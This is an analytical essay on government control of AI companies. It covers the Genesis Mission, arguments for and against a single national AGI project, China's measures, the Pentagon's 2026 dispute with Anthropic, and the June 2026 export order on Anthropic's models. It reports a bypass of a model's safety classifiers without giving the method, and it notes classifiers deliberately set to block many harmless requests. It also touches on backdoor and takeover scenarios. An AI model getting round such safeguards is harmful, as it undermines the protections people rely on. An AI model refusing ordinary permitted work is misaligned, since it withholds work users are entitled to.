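Congress did not create the program. A year later, on November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order for a different national effort, one "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), justifies the effort by citing a "race for global technology dominance". It does not mention AGI or the danger of losing control of AI.

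The Genesis Mission is a program to speed up science with AI. It puts the Department of Energy, which grew partly out of the Manhattan Project, in charge of a shared platform for researchers.

| Brought under the department's direction | Left outside it |
|---|---|
| Access to the government's scientific data | The data that companies train their own models on |
| Supercomputers and robotic equipment at the national laboratories | Companies' data centers |
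| Models and AI agents for particular sciences | General-purpose frontier models |
| Vetting of outsiders who use the platform | Decisions about when a company releases a model, and to whom |

Companies take part by agreement. The order requires the department to write clear policies on who owns inventions and how partners can protect trade secrets. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI among the partners.

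By July 2026 more than 15 federal agencies had joined the Genesis Mission, with over $5 billion in commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of the work looks like ordinary research. Skinner (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of the 278 projects the department chose, national laboratories lead 87, and companies lead only 19. The goals include finding treatments for childhood cancer and running the power grid more cheaply, but also designing and testing nuclear weapons parts faster.

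Five billion dollars is one percent of what the Stargate investors said they would spend on computing for OpenAI. The government could build useful scientific models with that sum, but it couldn't replace the frontier companies, and nothing in the order suggests it intends to try. The platform could still be a step toward control if it gave officials the staff and secure computers for a later takeover. So far, though, the government has used the Manhattan Project's name for a partnership in which companies keep their models.

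### The dispute over a single project

Security is the main practical argument for a single state project. A trained model's "weights", the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit on a set of disks, and anyone who copies them has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes every leading American laboratory as "almost certainly" penetrated by China, though outsiders can't easily check this. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal from it. He wants researchers to undergo strict vetting, work in secure rooms and accept limits on leaving their jobs.

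A second benefit would be time. Aschenbrenner argues that if the United States were one or two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead making sure that superintelligence was safe, which it couldn't do with a lead of only one or two months. A single project would also have no domestic competitors, whereas several companies would find it hard to slow down together because each would fear that another would carry on.

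Both claims about time hold only if the lead is large and officials are willing to let it shrink. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Better security might widen the gap, but China could still catch up through its own research.

Futerman doubts that officials would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, and during the missile gap Americans believed they were behind the Soviet Union when they were ahead. These are only two cases, but they involve the same security institutions that would run an AGI project.

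In a paper from late 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, compared having one Western AGI project with having several. They thought it was unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It could get more help from intelligence agencies, but it would be a more tempting target, and the government could help several companies protect their models without merging them. They also thought it was unclear whether a single project would reduce racing, because it could end the race among American companies but alarm China into moving faster.

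They were more confident that one project would concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, each limits what the others can do, and customers and governments can choose among them. A single project would leave a few people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Mainly for this reason, they tentatively concluded that centralizing would be a mistake.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He would rather trust those institutions than a chief executive. But he noted in a footnote that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without help from employees, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Likewise, a president whose soldiers and officials were mostly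 AI systems would not need the cooperation of the people Aschenbrenner relies on to refuse illegal orders.

### Whether rivals would allow it

Other critics think a national project would fail because of how other countries would respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that Leicht criticized, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, China would try to stop the United States from building it. A huge complex of data centers in the desert would be easy to find and hard to defend against cyberattacks or missiles. They therefore expect threats of sabotage to deter any such project.

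Hendrycks, one of the most prominent people to warn about AI, argued publicly against a Manhattan Project. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. He and his coauthors still want the state to do a lot, including tracking advanced chips and preparing to disable foreign projects, but they would mostly direct that power at rivals and smugglers rather than American companies.

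Corin Katzke and Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from around the same time. They start from two assumptions that people who favor a race usually make, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. From these they derive three dangers:

1. A country that is about to lose the race has a reason to attack before its rival finishes.
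2. A country that expects a close race has a reason to neglect safety, which makes it more likely to lose control of what it builds.
3. A government that wins has a technology that could overwhelm its own courts, legislature and voters.

The more valuable the prize, the worse these dangers become, so the premise that makes racing attractive also makes it reckless.

They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worthless. The remedy for a trust dilemma is a way for each side to check on the other.

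Much depends on whether such checks are possible. Inspectors can count large data centers, but they would have trouble telling what the chips inside are computing. Governments may also doubt that superintelligence would be decisive, and could then decide that a small chance of winning is worth the risk. The 1946 negotiations over atomic energy failed partly because only one side had the bomb. Futerman thinks AI negotiations have an advantage because nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither country would have to give it up, though this advantage would end once someone built it.

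### Making a single project safer

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to run a state AGI project without taking a position on whether the United States should centralize AGI. She notes that the government might not need new laws to do so. A literal reading of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law for wartime production, seems to let a president control the distribution of essential supplies. By taking most of the advanced chips for its own project, the government could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without seizing any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice.

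Her seven safety features include an agreed set of dangers that would halt development, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could trigger. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of each new model. Separate teams would measure and manage the risk. Another team would develop ways to check that other countries were keeping an agreement, in case the project had to stop and negotiate one.

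She also wants quick ways to pass bad news upward. Her model is a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

These proposals address some of Futerman's criticism, because a project with a binding board and a plan for stopping isn't committed to racing regardless of the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse asks leaders to keep open the option of giving up on AGI. But speed would be the main reason for creating such a project, and a president who had promised to beat China might ignore the board or persuade Congress to weaken it. The scientists in Chicago in 1945 also had technical knowledge and put their concerns in writing, but their appeal didn't change the decision to use the bomb. A board with legal power would be stronger than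 those scientists were, as long as its members could see the project's secrets.

### Security as a reason to leave companies alone

A few people called for a national project, but American politicians more often used the race with China to argue that the government should do less. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The ban didn't become law. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

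*Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects many such statements and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the bargain they offer, in which a country gives up safety oversight in the hope of a lasting lead. Companies joined in. OpenAI told the government that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership instead. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic, which has supported more regulation than its rivals, also asked officials to remove barriers to rapid government use of AI.

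The article relies on quoted examples rather than counts, so it can't show exactly how often people used security language for and against regulation. Its author also opposes deregulation and chose examples to illustrate an argument. But the examples come from both parties, several large companies and the White House, and they fit what happened in 2025, when the federal government took over no frontier company and Trump revoked the Biden order that had required companies to report their safety tests.

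AI companies wanted some government involvement. OpenAI asked for classified information about threats, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly. Those requests fit easily with the Commission's plan, which would have given AI companies contracts and first claim on supplies. In 2024 and 2025, treating AI as a security matter in Washington mostly meant helping the companies go faster. These ties could make it easier for officials to give the companies orders later, because the government would already be a customer and would know more about what they could do.

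### How China controls its AI companies

Public warnings about AI catastrophe have been much quieter in China, which makes it a useful comparison. The Chinese state already had substantial power over AI before 2025, mostly to control what chatbots say. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, companies must test a model with at least 20,000 questions before release and list thousands that it will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

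Rivalry with the United States has sometimes led Beijing to loosen these controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that in 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, and that scholars see this as partly an effort to help Chinese companies compete. Beijing kept its political censorship when it dropped the plan.

Since 2025 the Chinese state has taken more control over people and equipment. The Wall Street Journal reported early that year that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them to gain leverage over China. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees faced limits on foreign travel and that the company's owner held their passports. Later in 2025 regulators told large technology companies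 to stop buying certain chips from the American company Nvidia, which pushed them toward Chinese suppliers. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began reviewing whether the sale of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, to Meta had broken export rules.

The United States has not restricted the travel of American AI researchers in this way. But China has not merged its laboratories into one project either, and private companies still build most of its leading models.

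Safety warnings don't seem to explain these measures. Some senior Chinese scientists have warned about losing control of AI, and President Xi Jinping told the party's leaders in April 2025 that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". But travel limits and chip rules do little to prevent an accident. They protect secrets and reduce China's dependence on American technology, and the travel advice came soon after DeepSeek showed that China had secrets worth protecting. Outsiders can't see how Beijing makes such decisions, so private warnings may have mattered more than they can tell. The Communist Party also controlled companies tightly long before AI, which makes China an imperfect guide to what an American government would do without warnings. China's measures do show that a state can decide where AI researchers may travel and which chips companies may buy for reasons that have little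 to do with preventing catastrophe.

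## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI models, and punished the company when it refused. Anthropic is well known for warning about AI danger, and some commentators blamed those warnings for the dispute.

### The contract and the two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. In July 2025, the company signed a two-year deal with the Pentagon. Its terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

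These limits existed only as written terms, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and couldn't switch Claude off. Neither side disputed these facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. His heading for this instruction included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

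Dario Amodei defended the limits in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He opposed domestic surveillance on principle. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons on more practical grounds, because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for national defense.

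Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

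Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the risk assessment afterward, on March 2, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

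### What the laws allow

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct the distribution of scarce supplies and require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the act for its reporting rules. It is less clear whether the act could force a company to change its terms of use or retrain a model. No court had to decide, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act.

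The supply chain label instead lets the government keep a supplier out. Congress passed one version in 2010 because it worried about sabotage of military computer systems. That law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. The secretary must first determine in writing that milder measures aren't reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress. The law doesn't let the secretary bar a company from working with other agencies, or stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

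Hegseth also relied on a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached different results.

| Measure | Intended effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause | The military decides how to use the models it buys | Anthropic still refused it |
| Defense Production Act | Anthropic must supply Claude without the two limits | Hegseth threatened this but didn't do it |
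| Trump's order | No federal agency uses Claude | Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | No military contractor does any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled against it, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Claude stays out of sensitive military systems | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain | An appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic sought a rehearing |

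### What the courts decided about the Pentagon's motives

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In California, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Michael had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the military was running it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only their claim that they couldn't trust this company. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating after the designation, and by April were discussing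 how to use Mythos. (In June the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.)

The appeals court in Washington was more willing to trust the Pentagon, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

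On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

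Lin's ruling is more useful for understanding what caused the designation, because she examined the officials' motives in detail. A court can find that a fear was reasonable without finding that it was the real reason for an action. But neither court considered whether years of talk about powerful AI had made the Pentagon want to control it.

### Mock's Happy Meal

Casey Mock made that argument in a March 2, 2026 essay, *Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal*. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes it at length. Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has seen countless McDonald's commercials and is then driven past a McDonald's. In Mock's account, the communities that produced Anthropic supplied the commercials by saying for years that AI might end civilization or save it, and that whoever controlled it would control the future.

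Mock thinks that once politicians and journalists accepted this, they gave up the case for governing AI like a normal technology. He also blames the people who gave the warnings for expecting decision makers to pursue their interests sensibly and not planning for officials who act on impulse or out of spite.

Anthropic did give the Pentagon reasons to think AI was vital. Amodei began his public refusal by affirming "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States" and other democracies. An official who agreed might well object to a private company limiting how the military used AI. But the sentence is about rival states, as was Amodei's January remark about selling chips to China.

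Mock's explanation also doesn't account well for the Pentagon's experience with Claude. The military had used the model for about two years, so Hegseth could praise its capabilities without having read anything about the end of civilization. Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", which is odd if the administration believed that control of AI meant control of the future. He may have been blustering, since the Pentagon went on negotiating for it. Still, if officials wanted to own the technology, they had a law for compelling supply, but they chose to remove Anthropic as a supplier.

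### What the officials said

In their posts of February 27, Trump and Hegseth mainly defended the state's right to decide how it used what it bought. Trump objected to a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" telling the military how to fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He dismissed effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, as "sanctimonious rhetoric". Neither post mentions extinction, loss of control or a catastrophic accident.

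They also cited military usefulness. Hegseth said that the Pentagon needed "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

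Michael's risk assessment came closest to the language of AI safety. He wrote that AI models were opaque, could "drift" in their behavior, and might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, along with the government's distrust of Anthropic, was enough to justify the designation.

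Safety researchers have done much to spread the idea that nobody fully understands how these models work, so their warnings may have made the designation easier to defend. But Michael wrote his assessment three days after Hegseth had already announced the decision, and the danger he described was a hostile supplier, a much older worry than AI escaping human control.

### Companies that accepted the terms

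OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the day Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. The Pentagon didn't label either company a supply chain risk.

The leaders of both companies had also warned about AI. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk has called AI dangerous for more than a decade. If such warnings had made the Pentagon want to take control of AI companies, we would expect it to have targeted these two as well. The most obvious difference is that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

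OpenAI may have kept some limits of its own in its deal with the Pentagon. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater", but in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) he apologized for the message's tone and wrote that it didn't reflect his considered views. If the safeguards were real, the Pentagon could accept some limits, and its dispute with Anthropic was partly about who set them and how publicly.

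### An attempt to compel and punish

The dispute can be explained without any safety warning, which fits Wiblin's inference that fear of AI wasn't the motive. The Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply it, then punished the company's refusal in a way other suppliers would notice. The digital rights group EFF argues that the government wanted to punish an uncooperative company and had no legitimate security concern. That motive would explain why Hegseth made contradictory threats and why Michael kept negotiating with a company he had just called hostile.

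The Pentagon's defenders say it had a real problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military can't plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. Michael testified that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

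These are good reasons to look for another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. They don't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that made uniforms for the Army couldn't buy it.

Anthropic's warnings may have contributed in a different way from the one Mock describes, by angering officials who rejected them. In January Amodei published a long essay that warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for "bright red lines" against abuses by democratic governments. In her order, Lin treated his public statements about such limits as protected speech and found that they were a substantial reason for the punishment. If she is right, a warning did help to provoke the state, but not by convincing officials, as the argument that warnings lead to takeover requires.

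The government denied this. Its lawyers said that the Pentagon would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in private. They added that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after it refused to remove its limits. The dates support this argument, though it was also convenient for lawyers defending against a free speech claim.

Google's experience in 2018 suggests that the government doesn't always punish a company just for refusing. After protests by its employees, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. The first Trump administration didn't blacklist Google. But Google was letting a contract end, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep its military business on its own terms. Hegseth's Pentagon was also much more hostile to companies it considered political opponents.

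### How much control the state gained

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act belongs on the fourth step of the scale of state control, compelled supply, but he never carried it out. The supply chain designation doesn't fit on any step, because it gave officials no power over what Anthropic trained, when it released a model or which civilian customers it served. Hegseth's ban on contractors, however, would have interfered with those customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Lin blocked the broad bans after four weeks, but the designation under the 2018 law was still in force in late November.

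The Pentagon gained more lasting control through the "any lawful use" clause, which other companies accepted in their contracts. This is a mild form of soft nationalization. It covers only how the military uses their models, but it applies to every company that wants the Pentagon's business.

The Pentagon would probably have demanded the clause even if nobody had ever warned about AI catastrophe. Hegseth wanted it in all AI contracts and justified it by the military's need for freedom of action. But a company with no concerns about safety might have signed. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so its fears about AI help to explain why there was a dispute.

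## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The United States had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

The June 2026 export order is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument that warnings lead to state control. Anthropic had publicly called this kind of model dangerous and asked for the government to have the power to block such models. The government then blocked Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, officials also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had warned much less.

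### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous for general release. The model found flaws in software that experts had studied for decades, and it could combine several flaws into a working attack without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms through a program called Project Glasswing, and then to about 40 more software companies. The plan was for these firms to repair their software before hackers had a similar tool.

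OpenAI was also restricting access to models. It introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April through a program for vetted users and planned to offer banks, security vendors and infrastructure operators a successor, according to Dataconomy (2026).

Foreign governments and companies soon asked for access to Mythos to protect their own systems. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to name them, and in the meantime the administration began to review export controls, according to a Washington Post story summarized in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

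One of the additions was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Officials suspected the company of ties to China, which it denied. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Anthropic cut off the carrier at the government's request, days before the June 12 order. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model.

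If the Post is right, the government was considering export controls before the events that people usually blame for them. The Post's account calls for some caution because, as Gizmodo points out, the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, which reportedly triggered the order.

### The executive order of June 2

In late May, the White House shelved a nearly identical draft of the June 2 order after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order made early government access voluntary but gave security agencies a large role. Under its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Companies can also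 work with the government to choose which trusted partners get such a model first.

The order cites national interests, such as protecting computer systems, stopping foreign theft and keeping "global AI dominance". It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control.

### Amodei's request for a power to block models

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

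The next day Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that Mythos had put the danger beyond doubt. In 2025 his company had supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, and he now wanted binding rules. His model was the agency that regulates American aviation. His proposal had four main parts:

- A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.
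- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research by AI systems that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks.
- The law would limit this power to those four risks and include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Amodei wrote about protecting several things (referent objects). He mostly defended the rules as a matter of public safety, and said that stronger ones might follow if AI came to threaten humanity. Later he wrote that AI would probably become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation", and urged democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says this presents AI as a strategic weapon of nation-states. An official could reasonably have finished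 the essay thinking about China.

But Amodei also feared what a government might do with AI. He wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and worried that AI could not "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

### The 24 hours before the order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable that week and reported that they had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

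Accounts differ on how the subject came up. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy was already on a call with officials about something else. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems.

On the morning of June 12, Bessent met with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and others. The NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that they felt they had "proof". Amodei joined three calls that afternoon and argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than one that defeated all the safeguards. Officials wanted him to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

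Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The two sides disagreed about what had happened. David Sacks, who was still advising the administration, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and he had refused (Fortune, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials had never before said they considered Fable a security threat.

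### Who kept access, and how the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a group of "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restrictions, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
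| June 9–12 | The public, in the US and abroad | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Approved US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| From July 1 | The public again | The same US organizations, with talks about adding others |

In return, Anthropic promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. According to DW, Lutnick's letter said he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks.

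These promises gave the government a larger role before each release, though not the power to decide what Anthropic trained. Anthropic made them just after officials had shown that they could shut a product down in an afternoon. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

### Why the order was legally new

The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license and takes effect without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's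 country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government did not publish the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later identified the letter's two legal grounds. The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation meant to keep American technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

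Lawyers saw three new claims in the letter:

- **An AI model is itself a controlled technology.** A Biden administration rule of January 2025 had covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.
- **Using a model over the internet is an export.** The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.
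- **The military intelligence rule can apply to everyone.** The department had tied it to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible. Model weights fit the definition of technology well, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would therefore mainly have affected foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards. The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. To justify banning all foreign use, it would then have to show that the safeguards couldn't reliably stop such answers.

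Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was harsher. He told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. EFF raised the same free speech objection it had made in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption as a munition.

The government's existing legal powers seem to have influenced the form of the order. A bypass of Fable's safeguards would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy. But Commerce already had power over foreigners, so it responded to a problem with a product's safeguards with a ban based on nationality. This is close to McDonald's view that bureaucratic routine can turn an issue into a security matter without a dramatic speech.

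### Four explanations

The most popular explanation online was that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who said that if a company calls its product a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

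The best evidence for this view is Sacks's post, which the blogger thezvi reproduces. Sacks, an adviser who spoke for the administration, wrote that Anthropic "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked for regulation, so it had a duty to fix any flaw, "big or small". But he used the company's warnings to accuse it of hypocrisy. He didn't say the warnings had made officials fear Mythos, and he had dismissed the company's warnings as "fear-mongering" the previous October.

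thezvi replies that the government was responding to models that really were dangerous, and that Anthropic's saying so made no difference. That may be too simple, because Bessent and Wiles couldn't judge Mythos by themselves and someone had to explain it to them. But the NSA could judge it. The agency had reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks, so it didn't depend on press releases.

The reported bypass explains the timing of the order. Officials acted the day after Jassy's call and lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the technique. It is harder to see why the bypass alone would justify such a severe response. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same software flaws as Fable. Amazon's report also included code to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could write it, even Anthropic's small Haiku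 4.5. Anthropic was defending its product, but it also said that researchers at Commerce's testing center agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Officials may have been more worried about future bypasses than about this one.

A third possibility is that the administration was punishing an enemy. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier, and Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models from other companies. *They screwed us* (Willison, 2026) describes an Axios report that blamed personality clashes. The two sides argued about whether Amodei had been at a wellness retreat when the White House first called, and Anthropic said he had not.

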